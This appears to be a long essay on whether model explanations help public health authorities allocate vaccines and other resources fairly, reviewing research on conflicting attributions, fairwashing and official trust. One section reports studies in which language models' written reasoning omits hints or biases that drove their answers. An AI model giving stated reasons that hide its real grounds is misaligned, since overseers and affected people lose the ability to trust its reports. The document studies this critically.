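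*Assessing the effects of limited vaccine supply on risk-based vaccination strategies*, a simulation of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, found that attempts to optimise allocation often led to more infections than distributing the vaccine at random.

### When a simple rule costs more

A simple rule is likely to do badly when need shifts between places. *Geographical shifting of cholera burden in Africa* considers directing prevention to the 100 million people in the districts with the most cholera. Choosing those districts by their incidence in 2011–2015 would have reached 37 per cent of the cases in 2016–2020. Choosing them with perfect knowledge of the later period would have reached 66 per cent. No forecast would achieve all of that gain, but even part of it could justify a model that is harder to understand. If prevention covered only the 50 million people in the worst-affected districts,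 past incidence would have done about as well as perfect knowledge, so a ministry with a smaller supply would have less reason to want a better forecast.

Simple rules can also leave out the later effects of today's doses. Sending vaccine wherever infections are highest is easy to explain, but *A Multi-echelon Demand-driven Supply Chain Model for Proactive Optimal Control of Epidemics* (2025) finds that this approach weakens protection across the wider population in the long run.

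A simple plan can be enough even when the choice of plan makes a large difference. In Feng and colleagues' simulations of age groups, the choice affected infections most when vaccinating people with many contacts was either clearly better or clearly worse than vaccinating people with few. When one group clearly comes first, a rule as short as "oldest first" may capture most of the benefit, although it is harder to work out which group that is.

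Detailed predictions have the clearest advantage when need varies a lot within each area. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) compares two rules for sending outreach workers to tenants at risk of eviction. A neighbourhood rule sent them to every home in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties, while a targeted rule sent them only to the high-risk properties. On the same budget, the targeted rule reached considerably more high-risk households, even when the researchers fitted their model to St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States.

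This seems to conflict with earlier theoretical work by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises it, targeting individuals is better only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high. Mashiat and colleagues point out that in the earlier model, area-based plans could skip the best-off people, which door-to-door workers cannot do without individual predictions. They also found that eviction risk in St. Louis was more scattered than the city's segregation suggested.

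Refining the regional shares of vaccines may therefore achieve less than helping each region find the people who need doses most. The predictions needn't be opaque, since the eviction study compared fine and coarse targeting, and a readable score could also identify high-risk homes. In Sierra Leone, machine learning divided real medical supplies better than the existing spreadsheet did.

### Checking who gets the doses

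The kidney simulations show why an authority can't judge a model's fairness from its forecasts alone. Suppose East and South each have ten districts, and a dose would do equal good in all twenty. The forecast of that benefit is exactly right for every district in South. In East it is too high for five districts and too low by the same amount for the other five, so the average error is zero in both regions. If there are only enough doses for five districts, they will all go to the five East districts with forecasts that are too high.

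Before adopting a new forecast, a ministry could run its optimiser with both the old and new forecasts and compare what each region and disadvantaged group would receive. It should do this for readable models too, since the Cox model also shifted kidneys between ethnic groups. If a change is large, officials can ask whether it reflects a real difference in need or a difference in the records.

A plan can also leave a region worse off than having no vaccine at all, which a list of shares would not show. Tennant and colleagues estimated that, under the maximising plan for the Comoros at the lowest supply, there was a risk of about 19 per cent that Grande Comore would have more infections than if no animals had been vaccinated. They suggest that vaccination may delay an outbreak until a year when conditions suit the virus better. The list would show only that Grande Comore was getting few doses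 for its size.

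## Whether added explanations state the real reasons

Regions that lose doses need any added explanation to state the real reasons for the loss, which is harder for an allocation than for a single prediction. Suppose the ministry maximises deaths averted and guarantees no region a minimum supply. If South's forecast rises from 2 to 3.1 deaths averted per 1,000 doses, all 90,000 of East's doses move to South, although the move averts only 9 more deaths.

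A feature attribution could divide the 1.1 rise in South's forecast among South's inputs, but this would not explain the jump of 90,000 doses. The doses moved because South's forecast of 3.1 is higher than East's 3, and an explanation of South's forecast does not include East's figure.

Jumps like this are normal in linear optimisation. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) describes how the best plan stays the same for a while as one number in the objective changes steadily, then switches to a different plan. If a forecast instead sets a limit, such as the number of doses a region can use, the plan can change smoothly. But *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) shows that a smooth formula for the plan holds only near the current inputs, roughly while the same limits bind. An explanation based on such a formula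 can therefore be right about small changes but wrong about the larger change South wants to know about.

An analyst could try to attribute South's doses instead of its forecast, by running the optimiser on the forecast for each combination of known inputs. If only South's age structure is known, the forecast is 3.3 and South gets 90,000 doses. If any other input or combination of inputs is known, the forecast is below 3 and South gets none. If nothing is known, the forecast is exactly 3, which ties South with East, so each input's contribution depends on how the software breaks the tie.

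| Tie goes to | Recent incidence | Prior immunity | Age structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | −15,000 | −15,000 | +30,000 |
| South | −45,000 | −45,000 | 0 |

South's real allocation is zero in both rows. The explanations differ only because a tie arises when the analyst replaces all of South's data with averages.

### Different methods, different reasons

Attribution methods can also give different figures for the forecast itself. Shapley values put the contributions at −0.8 for incidence, −0.5 for immunity and +0.3 for age. Another common method withholds one input at a time and measures how far the forecast moves, which gives −0.6, −0.3 and +0.3. Both sets are correct, but the second gives incidence and immunity less weight because when one is withheld, the other partly makes up for it.

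Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then used four datasets to compare six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one case, and a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. One of the models was a neural network that predicted a COMPAS risk score from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so a fact near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

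Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, which is closer to what a health ministry might use. But LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of images almost identically. Many of the conflicting pairs also involved methods designed for neural networks, which an analyst couldn't apply to a tree-based model such as XGBoost. More worryingly, when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations that disagreed, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the person didn't know what to do.

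Researchers have since explained much of the disagreement but have not eliminated it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it mainly to how methods treat inputs that interact and inputs that are correlated, both of which are common in regional health data. To reduce the disagreement, the paper divides the data into groups of cases within which these problems matter less. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that no method can satisfy all of a short list of desirable properties, one of which is that the contributions add up to the whole gap, so someone always has to choose which property to give up. In October 2026, *XALIGN* (2026) still found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes gave the same input different weights, or even opposite signs.

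Explanation methods can disagree about whether a factor counted for or against a prediction, and that difference could change what a patient or a region does next. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four methods to one neural network's prediction that a person had diabetes. Three gave body mass index a prominent role, but LIME and one other method counted it towards diabetes, while SHAP counted it against. The fourth method ranked a measure of family history first.

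An explanation can also depend on which type of model the analyst trained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to models that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP values can still differ by model type. If a ministry replaced one type of forecasting model with another, it might have to send South a different explanation even if every region's forecast and share stayed the same.

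### Making an unfair model look fair

The methods in these studies disagreed without anyone trying to mislead, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built models to mislead. On real data, the models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as a model that used only race or gender, and those built to fool SHAP matched such a model in 75 to 91 per cent of cases. Yet LIME and SHAP usually attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. The deception worked because both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones, and a model can behave differently on them.

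*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that the importance SHAP assigns to an input depends on how that input is encoded, and that a vendor could exploit this to hide a model's use of race from an auditor. An analyst could also hide an input's influence by accident, by recording distance to a clinic in bands instead of kilometres.

An authority can also mislead people with a simple stand-in model, the kind of explanation Rudin criticised for being wrong in some cases. If the authority chooses which cases it gets wrong, the stand-in can look much fairer than the original. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and built a program to show how easy it is. Their program searches for rule lists that minimise

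(1 − β) × share of decisions mismatched + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Rudin's collaborators used nearly the same formula to find honest rule lists, but without the term for unfairness. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the real model.

The researchers imagined an organisation responding to a group of people who had complained. Its opaque model used US census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, and the proportions of men and women it predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points. The program found a rule list that matched 90.8 per cent of the model's decisions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. The researchers also tested responses to individual women whom the model had rejected, in cases where it treated men and women unequally among people similar to them. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave her the same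 result as the model but had no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

An explanation can match a model's decisions in almost every case and still hide much of the gap between groups. Suppose a ministry's model gives priority to 20 of 40 majority districts (50 per cent) and 2 of 10 minority districts (20 per cent). A simpler model, used to explain the first, gives priority to the same districts plus two more minority districts. The ministry could truthfully tell an auditor that its explanation was 96 per cent accurate, because the two models agree on 48 of 50 districts, but the explanation would show a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 30.

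Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise on four datasets and several kinds of opaque model. Stand-ins less than half as unfair as the originals matched more than 81 per cent of decisions on one dataset and more than 90 per cent on the other three. They also worked about as well for people outside the group that had complained, so an auditor couldn't expose them just by checking new cases. The researchers suggest computing the fairest and least fair stand-ins that match the model equally well. If the two differ widely in fairness, the stand-in that an authority chooses to show is weak evidence of how fair its model is.

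The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible when an auditor relies on added explanations without inspecting the model itself, even if everyone can see the model's predictions. The survey concludes that this limits what such an audit can guarantee, though the audit may still be useful.

Counterfactual explanations can be abused more simply, because several can be true at once and the authority chooses which to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. The lender tells her she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. It does not tell her that she would also have succeeded as a man, although its stated policy is to report the explanation that changes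 the fewest facts.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and its stated rule of preferring the fewest changes. In the first ten cases, every explanation was consistent with that rule. But when the auditor checked 100 cases, 8 explanations were worse than an available alternative. A provider can also look at all the possible explanations before announcing a rule that favours the one it wants. The researchers therefore recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance, instead of relying on auditors to detect selection afterwards.

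A ministry with a linear model is in a better position than that lender, because anyone with the data can calculate South's threshold of 3 exactly. But the ministry still has to choose which figures to mention. It could remove that discretion if, before the first batch, it published a rule for which figures every region will receive.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can turn any of these explanations into fluent prose. It can also recommend the shares itself, writing out its reasoning in a "chain of thought" before it answers. An official who reads this text will probably assume it describes how the model reached its answer.

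Experiments in 2023 cast doubt on whether models' explanations state the real reasons for their answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) summarises one in which reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers, but their written reasoning gave other grounds. In another, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. That paper suggests this happens because developers reward models for correct answers, and a model can reach a correct answer without accurately describing how it did so.

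Many later studies ask a model a question twice, adding a hint the second time that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 39 per cent of the time, but *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the figure for the same model at 74.8 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the hints and on what counts as a mention, so no single percentage reliably measures a model's honesty about its reasons. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), for example, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned a hint far more often when it was an equation than when it was a bare answer.

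An official who reads only the model's answer may also miss what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model that thinks in a separate text before answering. In 55.4 per cent of them the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. A ministry that uses such a model should keep the thinking as well as the final report, though the thinking may also leave something out.

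Besides artificial hints, models also leave out ordinary facts that affect their decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. It compared pairs of applications that differed in one respect to find differences that changed decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In one loan test, the pairs differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

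An applicant who received either explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered. A ministry could run the same test on district reports by changing only the name of the governing party, for example. Comparing a few hundred such pairs might reveal whether the party affected the recommendations, which a single report and its explanation could not show.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what a model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

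(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

This score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieved. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent achieves a quarter of the possible 20-point improvement. The 18 models' scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's explanations of its own judgements also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria.

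But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The better models misled the predictors in roughly 6 to 9 per cent of cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

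The wording of a question may also affect which standard of fairness a model uses. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models and 150 people the same problems about dividing ten treasures among four pirates, and examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model could see everyone's share and had to say whether its own was acceptable, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value, or whether it would prefer someone else's share. When asked whether to keep its share or swap, it mostly reasoned about its own gain. The main exception was a division in which nobody would prefer another's share, which the models recognised under either wording.

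The study involved pirates, whose concerns differ from a health ministry's, and it left out fairness based on need. Still, an official who asks the AI whether South's share is acceptable might get a different principle from one who asks whether South would prefer East's share. Either official could then present that principle to South as the ministry's reason, even though the ministry never chose it.

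Researchers are trying to check written reasoning against what happens inside a model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how ideas form and change across a model's layers as it writes, and trains a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from those ideas. This needs access to the model's internals, which a ministry that rents a commercial model will rarely have. Even with access, a written description of the internal activity may be inaccurate. Some programs that write such descriptions are rewarded in training only if the activity can be reconstructed from their text, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that inaccurate descriptions can pass this test.

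### Sharing out lead tests

Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, asked language models to divide 1,000 kits for testing children's blood for lead among the neighbourhoods of each of three cities, Chicago, New York and Washington, DC. The models had to find the data themselves and rank neighbourhoods by the number of untested children, past exposure to lead, the rate of high results among tested children, and the percentage of residents with public health insurance. The instructions did not say how much weight to give each factor.

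Afane and colleagues tested five configurations of three companies' products. Most used "deep research" modes, which search many sources and write a report. The researchers had identified three top-priority areas in each of the three cities, and they measured accuracy as the share of these nine areas that a model also ranked in the top three for their city.

| Configuration | Chicago | New York | Washington | Accuracy | Average minutes |
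|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.66 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.22 | 3.1 |

Accuracy averaged 0.46, and spending longer on the task did not reliably improve it. None of the five put West Englewood in its top three for Chicago, although it had one of the city's highest rates of lead exposure. In Washington, one postal area had nearly twice the rate of the next highest, but two configurations left it out of their top three.

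The reports accompanying these recommendations often looked detailed and well supported, but departed substantially from the data. The models cited old figures when the same source had newer ones, and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving evidence. These faults differ from unfaithfulness, because a report may accurately describe why a model favoured a neighbourhood and still rest on a bad source. The study didn't test whether the stated reasons had driven the rankings, so it shows only that persuasive reports can accompany poor allocations.

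Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the accuracy figures can't be used to judge current systems. The target ranking is also open to dispute because it was based partly on a priority score that Afane and colleagues devised. In Washington, Gemini gave just over half the kits to two areas where the rate of high results was below the city average but more than 40 per cent of residents had public insurance. The instructions called public insurance "a strong indicator of community vulnerability". Gemini may have given insurance status more weight than the researchers did, which would be partly a disagreement about priorities.

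The researchers' own weights contain an inconsistency. Their score for each neighbourhood is

α × rate of high results + β × untested children + γ × public insurance

They set α at 0.5 and derive the other weights from the correlation between public insurance and lead exposure. For a correlation of 0.6, the weight on public insurance, γ, is 0.3 in their text but 0.6 in their pseudocode (an outline of the program). The weight on untested children, β, depends on γ, so it is 0.35 in the text and 0.2 in the pseudocode. Public insurance therefore counts for slightly less than untested children in the text, but three times as much in the pseudocode.

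This could change who gets the kits. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same rate of high results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scores 0.8 for untested children and 0.3 for public insurance, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranks higher under the weights in the text, but the second ranks higher under the weights in the pseudocode. Anyone can find this mistake with a few lines of arithmetic, because Afane and colleagues published both sets of weights. The language models' reports cited sources but gave no such formula to check.

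### Using explanations to look for errors

People who favour added explanations can accept these results and still defend a more limited use. An analyst looking for mistakes doesn't need every explanation to be right. If an attribution shows that incidence lowered South's forecast by an unusual amount, the analyst can ring the region's laboratory and ask whether it was open. If the lead is false, the analyst has only wasted a phone call. A false explanation could do South much more harm if the region drops a good appeal or spends money on something that had no effect on its share.

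This use still requires an analyst to test each lead on the model itself by correcting the suspect figure, then rerunning both the forecast and the optimiser. Both reruns are needed because a correction can change South's forecast without changing how many doses any region receives.

When methods conflict, the analyst must check whether they are measuring the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, break the inputs down in the same way and use the same baseline, such as the average region. The analyst should then run each method with more samples to see whether its results stop changing. The conflict is a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as the most informative result. That is reasonable, but two versions of SHAP share many assumptions, so their agreement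 is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

Analysts can also test the explanations. Rawal and colleagues take the few inputs that an explanation ranks highest, find the real cases most similar on those inputs alone, and check whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. If they don't, the explanation has probably named the wrong inputs. This test always caught a deception of the kind Slack and colleagues devised. It could still pass an explanation that names an input merely correlated with the real cause, such as a minority's share of the population when the model uses distance to a hospital.

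For a language model, the equivalent is the paired test that Arcuschin and colleagues used, since a fact can change the recommendation without appearing in the written reasons. An outside auditor would need permission to run the model on altered data, not just a file of finished explanations. The auditor can investigate any strange input that an explanation points to, but an explanation that points to none doesn't show that the model used only appropriate inputs. LIME and SHAP found nothing strange in most of the decisions that Slack and colleagues' models based on race.

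## How explanations change officials' trust and judgement

An explanation that reveals a fault in a model helps only if the official who reads it notices the fault and changes the plan. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations, but these often measure instead how much people say they trust a system, or how often they follow its recommendations (reliance). Neither measure shows whether people's trust is warranted, because that depends on whether they follow good recommendations more often than bad ones.

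How much people trust an AI only loosely predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people did so. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations on a task closer to allocation, planning nurses' shifts. Users valued the explanations, and several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. But they did not accept more of the advice, and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly. Eye-tracking showed that they looked longer at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they were reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. This should worry a ministry, because the official who signs an allocation is supposed to check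 each region's share.

Even when explanations lead to more correct decisions, people's judgement may not have improved. Suppose an official sees 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound, and follows 70 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. The official is right 64 times, by following 56 sound recommendations and rejecting 8 faulty ones. If explanations make the official 5 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, the total rises to 67, although the official is no better at telling good from bad. A more direct measure is

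warranted trust = share of sound recommendations followed − share of faulty recommendations followed

This is 10 percentage points both before and after.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 when they saw its components separately. But in one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent of the time without them, and the difference was not significant. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

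### Advice that officials already agree with

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose where to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which location would seem more sensible. For example, officers expect cash-machine robbers to escape by motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the sensible location and whether it gave a short reason. The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

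| Recommended location | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.38 points more when it agreed with their own judgement. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, which was not significant. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more.

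Officers' average trust was above the midpoint of 4 even for recommendations that did not match what they already thought. Selten and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that officers trust only recommendations that do. The study also leaves open whether explanations affect trust. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so explanations could matter as much as agreement did. Any gain seems to have come when the AI contradicted the officers, which is when they would most want a reason, but 294 responses were too few to confirm this. Because neither location was the right answer, the study could not measure whether the officers' trust was warranted.

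Following only advice that matches one's existing beliefs does more harm when those beliefs are prejudiced. Selten and colleagues cite experiments on this tendency by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who call it selective adherence. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to the prediction simply because it came from an algorithm. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they later tested civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

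An official dividing vaccine between regions might show selective adherence, following the AI's advice more readily when it fits what he or she already thinks of a region. An official who thinks South is badly run may accept a low forecast for South without checking it, but phone someone to check an equally low forecast for North. An explanation could make this worse by giving the official a respectable reason to accept a figure he or she already wanted to believe.

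Explanations can change decisions when they reveal something people object to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a US lender, using an AI's predictions of default. Participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination.

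A health official whose superiors look only at how many deaths are averted nationally has a similar reason not to ask which regions the model disadvantages. The ministry could print the explanation on the page the official signs, so that nobody has to request it, but the official may still not read it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from an AI model's mistakes. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They asked each to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and estimate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how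 their accuracy changed when they also saw the model's predictions.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These should have revealed the AI's bias, but clinicians still lost most of the accuracy that they had lost without explanations. The improvement of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so explanations may have recovered almost two thirds of the loss, or none of it.

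The explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' study highlighted parts of an image. A clinician who sees a highlighted patch of bone has to work out how it affected the prediction, decide that it is irrelevant and then judge how far to discount the prediction. An official who reads that "recent incidence" lowered South's forecast is told which input was involved and can ask the region's laboratory about it. Officials might therefore do better than the clinicians, but the study gives no evidence that they would.

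Other clinical results vary. The radiologists whom Hatherley and colleagues cite did better with highlighted X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

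Asking staff which explanations they trust is a poor way to choose between methods. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians said that all three types of explanation they saw increased their trust in a model's predictions, feature attribution more than counterfactuals or rules. A health authority that went by this survey would choose feature attribution, even though different feature attribution methods often contradict one another.

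### Explanations that reassure the public

Members of the public respond to explanations more consistently than professionals do, at least in the trust they report. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared making an algorithm accessible with explaining its decision, in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision had the larger effect on trust. Some of this effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, though the results differed between scenarios. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues also found that explanations increased trust, but that access mattered too. FORRT's public record of replication studies lists the outcome as mixed.

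Louafi surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six automated systems, in fields including health and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to a system, but did not remove their concerns about privacy.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on police recommendations to citizens. In the second, with 1,005 people, some received specific instructions for getting the outcome they wanted. The researchers conclude that any form of explanation strengthens trust, and suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains.

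If they are right, a ministry could raise South's trust with an explanation that is empty or false. The fact that an explanation reassures people therefore does not show that their trust is justified. Studies of the general public also may not predict how a losing region would react. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on welfare benefits were the most sceptical of automated decisions about those benefits.

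### A regional risk map for overdose prevention

For *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 11 people from three county health departments in Pennsylvania, including public health experts, medical staff and administrators. They showed participants a prototype called Rx RiskMap, which could help a department decide where to concentrate its work on preventing drug overdoses. The study recorded what officials said about the tool but did not test whether it improved their decisions.

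The predictions came from an XGBoost model that used 20 facts about each person's prescriptions and background to estimate their risk of a fatal overdose within six months. When comparing a person who died with one who did not, the model gave the person who died the higher risk about 86 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated weekly scores for 2.8 million patients and averaged them by postal area and county. Officials saw the results on a coloured map, with charts of how each area had changed. When they selected an area, another chart used Shapley values to show which inputs contributed most to its score.

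The officials liked the map, which was better than anything they had, but doubted the data behind it. The model relied on the state's record of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Prescription opioids were a leading cause of overdose deaths when developers built the model, but more recent deaths increasingly involved illegal fentanyl and stimulants. One official said, "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago." Another pointed out that people with no prescriptions, who do not appear in the records, may be at greater risk. Some postal areas also crossed county lines, so a department could see a high score for an area that was only partly its responsibility.

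Sivaraman and colleagues note that prescription data have predicted overdose deaths fairly well even when the drugs involved were not prescribed, so the map could have been right despite the officials' doubts. A Shapley chart could not show whether the map overlooked people who used illegal drugs, because it only divides a score among the model's inputs. To check, someone would have to compare the map's predictions with recent deaths in each area.

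Many of the officials thought more about using the scores to persuade other organisations than about making their own decisions with them. They wanted to take the results to local government, the police and hospitals, but worried that a risk score would mean little to people without technical training. One asked how to turn the score into an "elevator pitch" for regional leaders. Another thought that a score of 12.2 would be hard to interpret by itself, but that a fall from 12.2 to 11.8 would show partners that the county was making progress. Others wanted a threshold that would trigger a specific action. Some also hoped that showing what they could do with data would encourage other organisations to share theirs, since data, especially hospital records, were hard to obtain.

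An official who has to persuade a police chief or a finance committee needs a short explanation of why one area should come first. The chart of important inputs seems to provide one, so misreading it could do a lot of damage.

### Mistaking a model's inputs for causes

The Pennsylvania officials expected the chart to show what was "driving" the risk score up or down. One saw the most important input improve while the score stayed the same, and asked what the county would have to do to change the score. Another noticed that a standard measure of opioid dosage lowered the score in the areas on screen, although higher doses should increase the risk. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that prescribers may already take care with patients on high doses, so fewer of them die.

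An area's score will not change if lower doses reduce it by 0.4 and more overlapping prescriptions raise it by 0.4. But even a chart that tracked every change in the score would not show which inputs caused overdoses. For example, the model's developers had data on how people paid for prescriptions. Suppose people who pay cash for opioids have a higher risk because some of them are hiding their purchases from an insurer. Cash payments would then help to predict deaths, but banning them would probably just lead those people to buy drugs elsewhere.

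The same mistake appears in published research. *Integrating explainable AI and One Health*, a review, praises a malaria model in Kenya because its explanations let health teams see not only where risk was highest "but also why". The influential inputs included rainfall and temperature, which affect mosquitoes, but also fever and muscle aches, which are symptoms of malaria. Because these symptoms don't cause malaria, reducing fever with paracetamol would not prevent infections.

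Readers are more likely to make this mistake once an explanation has left the department that produced it. The analyst knows that "cash payments contributed 0.3" describes a calculation, but by the time it reaches a county commissioner, it may have become "cash payments are causing overdoses here". Sivaraman and colleagues recommend keeping explanations consistent with changes in the score over time and between areas, which would have cleared up some of the officials' confusion. They also propose tools that would search the explanations for patterns and help departments turn them into narratives for their partners. Such tools would spread the mistake faster unless they distinguished what predicts overdoses from what causes them.

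More careful wording would help, such as "The model predicts higher risk in areas with more cash payments", which is accurate and short enough for a committee. A department that wants money to change one of the inputs needs separate evidence that changing it reduces deaths, such as a trial or a comparison with similar places that made the change earlier.

### From clinicians and citizens to regional allocation

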